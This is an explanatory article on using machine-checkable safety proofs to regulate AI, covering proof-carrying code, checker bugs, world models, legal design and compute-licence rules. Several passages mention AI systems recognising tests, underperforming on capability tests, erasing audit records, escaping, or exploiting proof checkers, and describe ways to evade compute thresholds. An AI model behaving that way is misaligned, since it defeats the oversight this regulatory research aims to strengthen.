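# Machine-checkable safety proofs as a tool for regulating AI and verifying AI agreements

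## What a machine-checkable safety proof is

A machine-checkable safety proof is a mathematical proof that a piece of software, or an action that software is about to take, meets a precisely stated safety rule. It includes enough detail for a computer program to check every step. Such proofs are part of formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving properties of hardware and software. By 2000, engineers routinely used automated provers on chip designs and critical software components, and researchers later proved, with great effort, that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, is correct.

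In the 2020s some AI researchers began to propose using such proofs to regulate AI. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that powerful hardware should run AI software only if it comes with a proof that it complies with agreed safety standards. Others hope that rival states could use proofs to verify an agreement on AI. Both ideas depend on anyone being able to check a proof without trusting, or even understanding, whoever wrote it.

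### Specification, proof and checker

A formal specification is a rule written in a mathematical language precise enough for a computer to check whether a proof establishes it. "The program must not harm the machine" is too vague, but *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) gives a small rule that is precise enough: a program may load data only from readable addresses, and an address x is readable if 0 ≤ x < 1000. A specification covers only what its author wrote down, so a program can satisfy Appel's rule and still compute the wrong answer or run forever.

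A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which either is an axiom or assumption or follows from earlier statements by one of a fixed set of rules. In Metamath, a computer language for writing such proofs, the only basic operation is substitution (replacing a variable with an expression), and no step may be left out. Its main collection holds over 40,000 proofs, built from the axioms of set theory.

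A proof checker is the program that reads the list and accepts or rejects it. The programmer Raph Levien wrote one for Metamath in about 300 lines of Python, and Tegmark and Omohundro cite it as evidence that a checker can be small and simple. Metamath's maintainers check the main collection with five checkers, written by different authors in five programming languages, because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

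Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of length 100. A checker needs only one pass through the string it is given. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* (2023) compares finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking one to recognising the needle.

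Good search methods reduce the number of candidate proofs a prover has to try. If a proof of length 2n splits into two halves that the prover can look for separately, the number falls from about 2^(2n) to 2^n + 2^n. For n = 20, that is a drop from about a trillion to about two million. But somebody has to guess where to split, and no method works for every theorem. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, trace this to results of Gödel and Turing, which imply that no prover of bounded size is general enough. Developers therefore keep adding features, and provers end up "large and ugly". But nobody has to trust the prover if a small checker verifies its output.

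### Proof-carrying code

Most AI proposals borrow an arrangement from the 1990s. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) addresses a problem in operating systems. A kernel, the core program with full access to the machine, sometimes has to run small programs from untrusted users. It can check every risky instruction while the program runs, but this is slow. It can also accept only code with a trusted digital signature, but a signature only establishes where the code came from, and unsafe code can be signed too.

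Necula and Lee moved the work to the producer of the code. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. It contains the rules of proof that the receiver accepts, the conditions the receiver guarantees when it starts the program, and a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program never breaks the safety rule.
2. The producer applies that procedure to its own program, proves the resulting formula, and sends the program and the proof together. The package is proof-carrying code.
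3. The receiver works out the formula again from the program that arrived, and checks that the proof is a valid proof of exactly that formula.
4. If the check succeeds, the receiver runs the program, as often as it likes, with no further monitoring.

Because the receiver recomputes the formula itself, an attacker gains nothing by tampering with the program in transit. Changing the program almost always changes the formula, and the old proof no longer proves it. In the rare case where the proof is still valid, the altered program is also safe.

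Necula and Lee tried this on four packet filters, short programs that decide which network messages an application receives. The policy allowed a filter to read only the message and a small scratch area of memory, and to write only to the scratch area. Their prover, which they called "a toy", took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no human help. The checker, about five pages of C code, took 1 to 3 milliseconds, which is more than a thousand times faster. The filters also ran about ten times faster than equivalent filters run under the standard method of the day, which interpreted each filter and checked it as it ran.

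These were tiny programs, of 8 to 47 instructions, and none contained a loop. Loops are where proofs about programs become difficult.

### A loop that never reads outside its array

The following program adds up the n numbers in an array called a:

```
i = 0
total = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The array's slots are numbered from 0 to n − 1. If n is 3, the slots are 0, 1 and 2, and reading a[3] would fetch whatever lies next in memory, perhaps somebody's password. So the receiver publishes a rule that the program may read a[k] only when 0 ≤ k < n. The receiver also guarantees that n is a non-negative whole number.

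Testing cannot settle whether the program obeys the rule for every n, because there are too many values to try. The producer instead supplies a loop invariant, a statement that holds every time execution reaches the top of the loop. Here 0 ≤ i ≤ n will do. The receiver's software then derives three statements that need proof:

1. The invariant holds at the start: if n ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n.
2. The read is safe: if 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n.
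3. Another round preserves the invariant: if 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i < n, then 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n.

Together these cover every round of the loop for every possible n. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), handles loops in this way, with one formula for entry to the loop and another for going round it. A full proof of the second statement takes four lines:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ≤ i and i ≤ n | assumption: the invariant |
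| 2 | i < n | assumption: the loop's own test |
| 3 | 0 ≤ i | left half of line 1 |
| 4 | 0 ≤ i and i < n | lines 3 and 2 joined by "and" |

Checking this proof requires no understanding of arrays. At line 3, the checker looks up the rule "from *A and B*, infer *A*" and confirms that line 1 has the form *A and B* and that line 3 matches the *A* part. At the end, it compares line 4 with the statement the receiver derived.

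Now suppose the programmer had made a common mistake and written the loop's test as i ≤ n. The second statement becomes "if 0 ≤ i ≤ n, then 0 ≤ i < n", which is false when i equals n. No other invariant would work, because the program does read a[n], so a sound checker will reject every attempted proof. But a rejection alone doesn't show that a program is unsafe, since the checker would also reject the correct loop if its proof were missing a line. And a loop that added each number twice would pass, because the rule covers only which slots the program reads, not whether the total is right.

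In a later textbook chapter, also called *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula explains that the producer has to send the invariant because the receiver's software might otherwise loop forever as it scanned the code. Necula and Lee had to write their invariants by hand for a routine of just 39 instructions, and they named this the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically.

### What a checked proof still takes on trust

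The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a checked proof to mean what it appears to mean. The checker may be the smaller part of it. Appel and colleagues set out to build the smallest useful system for proof-carrying code, and their trusted software came to under 2,700 lines, compared with 50,000 to 200,000 for Java systems that did a comparable job. The safety specification took up 1,865 of their lines, and more than half of it described how one processor's instructions behave. An error in the specification would let the checker approve a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

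The trusted base also includes the hardware. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists working hardware among the assumptions behind the kernel's proofs, and notes that the proofs leave out about 1,200 lines of startup code.

Checkers themselves can fail. In July 2026 the developers of Lean (2026), a widely used proof language, fixed a bug in its central checker that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, even a false one. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's recommended procedure for checking possibly dishonest proofs was immune to that bug, but six days later the developers fixed another, found by Ramana Kumar, that got past the procedure. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not share this second bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit it and an unrelated flaw in nanoda at the same time. This weakens the case for relying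 on several independent checkers, because they protect well against accidents but less well against an author who studies each checker for weaknesses. A regulator would face that situation with proofs written by a capable and possibly hostile AI.

### Three different claims

"Provably safe AI" may refer to any of three claims, and proving one does not prove the others.

The most modest claim is that a particular piece of code, such as the array loop, or a particular action obeys a rule. Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea to actions that an AI system recommends. For example, a DNA synthesis machine would not run without a proof that the job is safe. The system that designed the DNA could remain a black box, because the proof is about the DNA and not the system. But "safe" is much harder to define for DNA than for an array, and the proof would depend on a mathematical description of the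 relevant biology.

A far stronger claim is that a trained model will behave safely in any situation it encounters. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes such a guarantee as a quantitative assurance that the system satisfies a safety specification relative to a world model, which is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. If it is wrong, the guarantee may fail even though the proof is valid.

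Sceptics doubt that anyone can do this for a general AI system. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a revision of physics could make the proof irrelevant, and who suspects that any design simple enough to prove safe would need an infeasible amount of computation to run. Tegmark and Omohundro partly agree. They expect that deployed proof-carrying software will mostly not consist of neural networks, whose inner workings look "far too messy", and they hope instead to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Tegmark described a toy case in the 2023 talk, in which an automated tool extracted a Python program from a small network that had learned to add binary numbers. The researchers then proved that this program adds any two numbers correctly, but the proof doesn't cover the network itself.

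The remaining claim is that a computation took place as declared. A company might declare which training program it ran, what data and how much computing power it used, and which model resulted. A proof of that statement would not show whether the model is safe, since an accurate record can describe the training of a dangerous model. It also would not show whether the company ran other computations that it never declared.

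Domestic proposals mainly need proofs about code and actions, because a proof mandate has to be applied to one program or one action at a time. Such a mandate is a law that lets an AI system run or take certain actions only with a checked proof. The more ambitious proposals also need proofs about whole models. Tegmark and Omohundro want owners to be able to require that an AI never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons, and those requirements cover everything the system might do. International proposals depend first on proofs about past computations, since each state wants to know what the other has done with its chips. They also need evidence about undeclared compute, the AI chips that a party has hidden, which proofs about declared computations can't provide. If a treaty obliged its members to run only software that meets a common rule, they would need proofs about code too.

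### Zero-knowledge proofs and attestation

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls differ in colour, without telling him which is which. Ben holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again, and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, Ana could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. Practical schemes use mathematics instead, and in principle a developer could use one to show that a training run stayed under an agreed limit while keeping its data and model secret. Unlike an ordinary proof, a zero-knowledge proof leaves a cheat a tiny chance of success, and most schemes rely on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to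 solve.

Attestation is a chip's signed statement of what software it is running. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, and a distant party can verify the signature. This would let an inspector confirm that the program on the chip is the one whose proof passed the check. Much like the signatures that Necula and Lee found insufficient, attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. It also fails if someone extracts the key from the chip.

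### Why a fast takeoff raises the stakes

A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within months or less, which is too quick for ordinary lawmaking. The worry dates back to at least 1951, when Alan Turing said that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Tegmark and Omohundro quote this remark at the start of their paper.

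Regulators usually revise safety rules after failures. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause, and the rules change a year or several years later. This works if the failures are survivable and the next design is much like the last one, but in a fast takeoff neither may be true. Tests of one system might be poor evidence about a successor a few weeks later, especially if the successor can recognise a test. A proof is attractive here because it covers in advance every case within its specification, including cases nobody thought to try, and because greater intelligence doesn't help an author prove something false. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, then it can be violated, and a powerful enough AI may well find out how. In principle that is right, but the shortest proof of a true property may be far too long to find or store,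 so not having a proof is weak evidence of a flaw. Even with a proof, people would need to learn from mistakes in the specification and the world model, and they would have to get both right before the takeoff began.

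## What a law requiring proofs would say

A law requiring proofs has to specify who must prove what, who checks the proof, and what happens when there isn't one. As of December 2026, no AI law requires a formal proof, and it seems no AI bill would. Outside AI, Swiss law requires mathematical proofs for online voting systems, and regulators of aircraft, security products and trains accept proofs in place of some tests.

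### Who would have to prove what

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme to drug approval. Before a company can sell a new drug, it must convince experts at an agency such as the US Food and Drug Administration that the drug meets safety standards. The developer of a potentially harmful AI would likewise have to show that the system meets standards that society has agreed on. The law would oblige every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to make sure that its machines won't run code without a proof of compliance, so no official would decide the case. Tegmark and Omohundro expect this to draw industry money into AI safety, much as drug approval draws money into clinical trials.

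Drug approval is only a partial analogy, because officials use statistical evidence from clinical trials to weigh a drug's benefits against its side effects. A proof checker gives a yes or no result on one fixed question, so whoever writes the standard has to do all the weighing beforehand.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* puts the burden of demonstrating safety on developers once a system passes some threshold of risk or capability. Society would set the limits, ideally through collective deliberation. A limit might be a curve that gives the acceptable number of accidents per year for each level of severity. The developer could offer a proof that the system can never break the limit, a proved upper bound on the probability that it will, or, if neither is feasible, an estimate of that probability that converges as the developer uses more computing power.

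*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) gives the regulator a larger role. The regulator would list the kinds of catastrophe that matter and set an acceptable risk for each, and developers would have to show that they stay below it. The example thresholds include 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. The US nuclear regulator's limit on damage to a reactor core is once in 10,000 years, but these thresholds have no unit. A real law would have to specify whether they apply per year, per model or to the whole industry, because those would be very different rules.

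Testing alone could hardly establish such figures. To be 95% confident that a failure has a probability below 1 in 100,000 per trial, a developer would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble real use. Wasil and colleagues suggest that regulators could also require formal verification, alongside evidence about a model's behaviour, its internal workings and the developer's security and safety culture. They concede that few formal safety guarantees existed for frontier systems when they wrote. They think that if researchers found a way to build powerful AI with such guarantees, governments might have to forbid any other way of building models above a certain capability.

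In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro argues that lawsuits can't regulate advanced AI. Liability law makes companies careful by letting victims sue, but victims must first know whose system harmed them. An advanced AI could hide its origin or erase the audit records. It might also be a modified copy of a public model, such as one of Meta's Llama models, which people have downloaded more than a billion times. Omohundro would therefore place a gatekeeper, called a provable contract, between the AI and whatever it acts on. The AI proposes an action and supplies a proof that the action obeys the rules, and the gatekeeper carries out the action only if the proof is valid. Bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could write contracts for security and correctness that many users share.

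Anonymity is also a problem for a proof mandate, since someone running a copied model on an untracked computer can ignore it. Omohundro accepts that people will run such models, but points out that most of the harm comes from what the models then do in the world. Cloud providers, drone makers and social media sites could refuse any AI without a reliable record of its origin. This helps only where such checks exist, and an attacker would look for a target without them.

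### Switzerland's proof requirement for online voting

Swiss voting law gives some idea of what a statute requiring proofs might look like, although none of these works is a draft of one. Under the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery Ordinance of 25 May 2022 on Electronic Voting* (2022), online voting needs a separate authorisation for every ballot. An annex requires two mathematical proofs about the system's cryptographic protocol, which specifies what messages the system's parts exchange and what each part computes. A symbolic proof treats encryption as unbreakable and shows that no sequence of messages lets an attacker cheat. A cryptographic proof shows that a successful attacker would have to solve a problem that experts consider too hard. In its commentary, the Chancellery describes such proofs as usual academic practice.

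The law requires proof that a voter can find out whether malware has changed their vote on its way to the ballot box, and that auditors can detect votes that someone later adds, alters or removes. The proofs must also show that an attacker who changes a vote has at most a 0.1% chance of faking the confirmation the voter receives.

Swiss law on electronic voting also specifies what the proofs may assume, in wording that dates back to a draft, the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery Ordinance on Electronic Voting* (2021). The proof that voters can check their own votes must hold even if an attacker controls the voter's device, the servers that relay the votes, and three of the four separately run "control components", but it may assume that the fourth is trustworthy. A similar list would matter a great deal for AI, because a developer who can choose the assumptions can prove almost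 anything safe.

The Swiss rule still requires less than the mandates people propose for AI. It doesn't require machine-checkable proofs, so human experts judge whether the proofs are convincing. The proofs also cover only the protocol, and errors can enter when it is turned into software. In early 2021, for example, Swiss Post's voting software checked that certain messages carried a valid signature but not who had signed them. An attacker might have used this to impersonate the one control component that had to be honest for the argument to hold.

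### Scope and threshold

Legislators drafting a law that requires safety proofs would first have to decide whether it applies to models, programs or actions. A rule for models would catch a dangerous system before anyone used it, and the regulator would deal with only a handful of developers. But nobody can yet prove much about a whole frontier model, so for now such a rule would amount to a ban. Some people would welcome a ban, but legislators should understand this effect before they vote. A rule for actions is more practical, because the model can remain a black box and the proof only has to cover, say, one order to a DNA synthesis machine. However, someone has to list the dangerous actions and guard every machine that can perform them. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to AI chips, the factories that make them and their supply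 chains.

Legislators must also decide who is responsible for meeting the requirement. Developers know their systems best, while providers of powerful hardware are fewer and can stop code from running. The law can apply to both, requiring developers to produce proofs and hardware providers to refuse to run code that lacks one.

The law would also need to set a threshold above which the duty applies. Existing laws mostly base it on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A developer can calculate this number in advance and an auditor can check it, but it is a crude measure of danger because better training methods produce more capability from the same number of operations. A capability threshold is closer to what people fear, but someone has to test for the capability first, and a model might perform below its ability on the test. A threshold based on risk, as in *Affirmative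 safety*, fits the law's purpose best but is the hardest to measure.

The threshold could also be an event. O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, propose "automatability triggers" in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026). A legislature would pass a rule now that takes effect only once AI tools have brought the cost of compliance below a set level. They have in mind tasks such as running evaluations, compiling reports and disclosing incidents. The idea may suit proofs even better, since finding a proof is usually the main expense and an AI can do it.

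Such a trigger would keep a proof mandate from shutting down an industry that had no way to comply. It would also help small companies, which find compliance costs harder to bear. These costs can be large. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that quality rules account for 23% of the cost of concrete in nuclear plants and 41% of the cost of steel. But AI might become capable of causing a catastrophe before it can cheaply prove its own software safe, while the mandate is still dormant. A legislature worried about this could set a date when the mandate takes effect regardless, or apply it at once to the few uses where proofs are already feasible.

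### The published specification

Someone then has to turn the legal standard into a formal specification, which is itself a hard problem. A public body such as NIST could write one specification for everybody, so that all developers face the same rule and outsiders can look for mistakes in it. Alternatively, the developer could propose a specification for the regulator to approve. That specification would fit the particular system better, but the developer has an incentive to propose one that is easy to satisfy. Switzerland takes a middle course, in which the law states the requirements and permitted assumptions in ordinary language, the developer puts them into mathematics, and examiners judge whether the mathematics matches the law.

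A statute should also settle which version prevails when the formal text and the ordinary-language text disagree. Suppose the law forbids helping anyone to make a biological weapon, the formal rule lists a thousand dangerous DNA sequences, and a developer's system produces a harmful one that isn't on the list. If the formal text prevails, the developer has complied. Developers can then know in advance whether they are within the law, which is much of the appeal of a proof. If the ordinary text prevails, a court can still find a violation, but a valid proof no longer guarantees compliance. One compromise would treat the proof as a defence against penalties but let the regulator order the system shut down.

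The specification also has to include the assumptions. For an AI that acts in the world, these make up the world model. The law could follow the Swiss example and specify which parts of that model a developer may assume without proof.

### Submission and checking

The developer would submit the program, the proof, and a note of which version of the specification the proof addresses. In the purest form of the scheme, the submission goes straight to the machine that will run the program, and no regulator sees it. This is fast and protects trade secrets. Sending the submission to a regulator as well would create a record and let the regulator notice if, for example, twenty companies had exploited the same gap in a rule.

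A law requiring proofs would have to specify how much developers must publish. Swiss voting law requires the voting system's source code and documentation to be available free of charge and without registration, and the Chancellery considers it appropriate to publish them about six months before use. Anyone may study them and publish the flaws they find, and the cantons must ensure that useful security reports are rewarded. Publishing a powerful AI model in the same way would give it to everyone, including the people the law is meant to stop. The law could instead require developers to publish the theorem and its assumptions while keeping the program confidential, perhaps with a zero-knowledge proof that the theorem holds for that program.

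A proof checker can often confirm within seconds that the proof establishes the theorem. By comparison, the average US environmental impact statement took 1,675 days to complete, according to a 2014 estimate cited by O'Keefe and Frazier. But if the developer had any freedom in writing the theorem, people must also confirm that the theorem matches the law and that any description of the system it relies on is accurate. That could take months, which would remove most of the speed advantage. This is a good practical reason for the state to publish the theorem itself, so that each submission needs only the mechanical check.

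Where human examiners are necessary, developers may be able to pay more and move faster to hire them, but an examiner who depends on a developer for work may be reluctant to fail that developer. Switzerland changed its rules for this reason, and the Federal Chancellery now commissions most of the examinations. California's legislature has passed a bill on independent bodies that would examine AI safety claims, according to Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*. The bill then went to Governor Gavin Newsom for signature.

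### Permits and amendments

The law could automatically grant a permit to any system whose proof passes, which would be quick and would leave officials no room for favouritism. Or it could let the regulator refuse a system that meets the formal rule but is plainly dangerous in a way the rule doesn't cover. Most legislatures would probably want at least an emergency power of this kind, because otherwise officials might have to let a system they know is dangerous run because it has a valid permit.

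Permits could last until the program changes, or they could expire. The assumptions behind a valid proof can become false over time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely, a record that loses much of its value if human drivers start to drive more aggressively around such cars. A proof that relied on a model of human drivers would have the same weakness. Regular renewal, like Switzerland's ballot-by-ballot authorisation, forces somebody to recheck the assumptions, but it makes more work for everyone.

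The law would also have to settle who pays if a system with a valid permit hurts someone. Immunity from liability would give developers a strong reason to obtain a proof, but it would weaken their reason to report a gap in the specification. If developers remained liable, they would still have that reason to report gaps, at least where victims could identify the system.

Software changes constantly, and each change to a program requires a new proof. Tegmark and Omohundro note that developers can often divide a program into parts that carry their own proofs, so updating one part needn't mean proving the rest again. In Switzerland, a canton may rely on an earlier examination if it lists all the changes and shows that they are minor and don't increase the risks.

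Changing the rule is more delicate than changing a program. Tegmark and Omohundro propose handling it with provable meta-contracts, which are formal rules about how other rules may change. One might set an exact voting procedure for amendments, and another might require every contract to obey local law. If the rule is easy to amend, the regulator can fix mistakes quickly, but anyone who captures the amendment procedure can authorise whatever they like. Making amendment harder reduces that risk but leaves mistakes in place for longer. The law would also have to specify what happens, after a change, to systems with permits under the old rule. Cancelling the permits at once is the safe choice if the old rule had a dangerous gap, but a grace period makes more sense if hospitals or power grids depend on those systems.

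### Appeals

A developer who fails the check would have little to dispute in court, since anyone can rerun the checker and get the same answer. The serious disputes would be about whether the system was above the threshold, whether the specification was lawful, and whether a safe system should be exempt because nobody can find a proof for it. The last dispute is bound to arise, because even the shortest proof of a true statement can be impractically long.

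Swiss law allows exemptions in exceptional cases. The canton has to name the requirement it can't meet, justify the exception, and describe what it will do instead and why the remaining risk is low enough. In the Chancellery's example, a canton may drop the voter's individual check in an election where voters type in a name of their own choosing. For AI, exemptions would prevent some absurd refusals, but companies that found the proof too expensive would also seek them. A cautious legislature might therefore allow exemptions only below a certain level of risk.

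Automated enforcement also makes appeals harder. Tegmark and Omohundro want compliance to come from hardware that can't run noncompliant programs, not from fear of the courts. But unless the designers build in a way to carry out court orders, a judge who rules for the developer can't make the hardware run the program. Nor can a judge make it stop running a program after an outsider persuades the court that the permit was a mistake. A workable statute would have to specify these powers before the hardware was built.

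### Proofs that regulators already accept

Aviation regulators accept proofs but don't require them. Developers of airliner software follow a standard called DO-178C, and a supplement, DO-333, explains how they may use formal methods to meet it. Brown, Delseny and colleagues describe the effort to write this guidance and get formal methods recognised. According to Military Embedded Systems, Airbus had already used a tool called Caveat in 2002 to prove that software for the A380 met its low-level requirements, which describe what individual pieces of code must do. These proofs replaced unit tests, in which engineers run each piece separately. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that replacing tests with proofs was cost-effective for both Airbus and Dassault-Aviation because it saved time on work they had to repeat during maintenance.

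Developers who use proofs must still test their software on the aircraft's own type of computer. A proof about source code doesn't automatically hold for the compiled program, so they also need further justification before they drop tests of the compiled program. An industry forum wrote a separate paper on this subject, *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020). NASA's *DO 333 case studies* explains that the agency expected developers to need more guidance than the supplement offered. In 2012, NASA had Boeing and Rockwell Collins start work on examples. AI developers would probably need the same help, even with a clear law.

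The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, goes further at its highest level, EAL7. The developer must supply a formal model of the security policy, a formal description of the design, and a proof that the two agree. Evaluators still test the product and try to break into it. The few products that have reached this level tend to be simple, such as data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction.

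A larger example is the driverless line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998. Engineers wrote its safety-critical software using the B method, in which they refine a formal specification step by step into code and prove each step correct. The software had about 86,000 lines of code and required proofs of roughly 27,800 statements, about 8% of which needed human guidance. The engineers skipped unit tests for this software but still tested the system as a whole.

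In the Métro project, people wrote the code to fit an existing specification. Nobody writes a neural network that way, so these successes are better evidence for proofs about the ordinary software around an AI than for proofs about the model. The aviation rule also suggests a less strict law, under which a developer who proves a property could skip some of the tests for it. This would give companies a reason to use proofs well before a law could sensibly require them.

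### What AI laws ask for now

The main AI laws ask for tests, documents and safety plans:

| Law | Who it covers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Model evaluations, including adversarial testing; risk assessments; reports of serious incidents |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Providers that sign it | A safety and security framework, and a report on each model |
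| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | A published safety framework, a transparency report for each new model, and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A published safety framework and incident reports |

The EU AI Act calls for evaluation tools that reflect "the state of the art". For now that phrase means testing, though it might one day cover formal verification.

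*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave the public exposed. California therefore trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives public bodies powers to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a serious objection to requiring proofs, since a proof mandate is about as prescriptive as a rule can be. It has less force when the requirement to be proved changes slowly, such as the rule that nobody may read a file without permission.

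Federal proposals in the United States go further than the state laws but would work differently from a proof mandate. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would let the government block a release if it found an imminent risk that the model would kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Under Anthropic's draft, someone would have to establish that a model is dangerous before the government could stop it. A proof mandate would instead require the developer to establish that the model is safe, so the model would not run if nobody could establish either.

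A first proof requirement could fit within existing laws if it were narrow enough. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A regulator could ask for proof that the software protecting a model has that property, years before anyone could prove much about the model itself.

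## Writing the rule as a formal specification

Under a proof mandate, developers must prove a theorem, so someone has to translate the legal rule into mathematics. This is routine for a rule about how a program uses memory. A rule about the outside world also requires a mathematical description of the part of the world it concerns. Much of the dispute over safety proofs is about whether anyone can write such descriptions well enough.

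### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* divides the problem into three parts. The world model, m, predicts what may happen after each action the AI system could take. The safety specification, ψ, assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a system in a given world model, such as the probability that the system stays within the rule. The verifier computes or estimates this number, written ψ(π, m), where π is the system's policy for choosing actions, or finds a range that contains it. The system passes if the result lies in a set of acceptable values.

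The world model can give a range of probabilities instead of a single prediction. Suppose a delivery drone must stay inside its flight corridor with a probability of at least 95%. Engineers know only that wind will push it out on somewhere between 1% and 3% of flights. The verifier calculates that the drone stays inside with a probability between 97% and 99%. The drone passes because the whole range is above 95%.

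The framework accepts a proof that the system never breaks the rule, a proved upper limit on the probability that it will, or an estimate that improves with more computing power. Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that such an estimate may still be missing some kinds of failure when someone reads it. That makes it a poor basis for a permit. An official who sees an estimated risk of 0.1% can't tell whether another week of computation would raise it to 5%. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades verifiers from 0 to 10 and puts such estimates at levels 6 and 7. It reserves the term "strong guarantees" for level 8 and above, where the developer at least knows how much remains unexamined.

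All of these guarantees depend on the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a rule proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.001, that is 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000. These are minimum figures, and the actual probability may be much higher. Someone has to estimate ε separately, because the proof does not provide it.

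### A licence rule for large training jobs

Suppose the law forbids a data centre to run a training job of more than T operations without a licence. In logic, with ∀ for "for every" and → for "if … then", the rule might be:

```
∀t ∀j:  ops(j, t) > T  →  licensed(j, t)
```

Here ops(j, t) is the number of operations that training job j has performed by time t, and licensed(j, t) is true if the job has a valid licence at that time. Under this formula, if a licence expires after the job has passed T, the data centre breaks the rule at that instant, even if it stops the job at once. The English rule is vague about this case. For simplicity, we assume that licences are permanent.

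The data centre's scheduler is the program that hands out work to the chips. It keeps a count for each job, starting at 0. Before it gives job j a batch of b operations, it checks that either count(j) + b ≤ T or the job has a licence. If so, it adds b to the count and releases the batch. Otherwise it refuses. As with the array loop, the proof uses an invariant:

```
∀j:  count(j) ≤ T  or  licensed(j)
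```

1. The invariant holds at the start, because every count is 0.
2. If a licensed job receives a batch, it still has its licence afterwards.
3. If an unlicensed job receives a batch, the scheduler has checked that the new count is at most T.

This result is about counts, but the law is about operations, so the proof also needs an assumption from the world model that ops(j, t) never exceeds count(j). The counter may overcount operations but must never undercount them. Under this assumption, any job with more than T operations also has a count above T, so by the invariant it has a licence.

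A checker would accept this proof once someone had written it out in full. But if T is 10^26, a developer could train a much larger model without a licence.

One way to avoid the licence requirement is to split the training job. The developer trains a model for 0.6 × 10^26 operations, saves it, and starts a new job that loads the saved model and trains it for another 0.6 × 10^26. Neither job needs a licence, but the model has received 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total. Every assumption in the proof is true, so the error is in the rule itself.

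The counter could also misreport. If it records only half of what a job does, an unlicensed job can perform 2 × 10^26 operations before the scheduler stops it. The world model is then false, even if the rule is correct.

The developer could also use chips outside the system. In the proof, "every job" means every job the scheduler handles, so the theorem doesn't cover a rack of chips in the next building.

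A better rule can deal with the split job. Let history(j) be the set that contains j and every earlier job whose saved model j builds on, directly or through other jobs. The repaired rule adds up the operations of the whole set:

```
∀t ∀j:  (sum of ops(k, t) for all k in history(j)) > T  →  licensed(j, t)
```

The scheduler must now stop the developer's second job after 0.4 × 10^26 operations unless it has a licence. The proof works much as before, with a sum of counts instead of a single count, as long as jobs load models only from finished jobs.

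But the repair also assumes that the scheduler knows where each job's starting model came from. A developer might get around this by copying the saved model out of the data centre and uploading it again as ordinary data. A developer can also train a new model on an old model's outputs. If the old model counts as part of the new one's history, almost anything trained on recent web text might need a licence, because AI systems wrote some of that text. If it doesn't count, the developer can pass on much of what the old model learned without its operations counting towards the new model's total.

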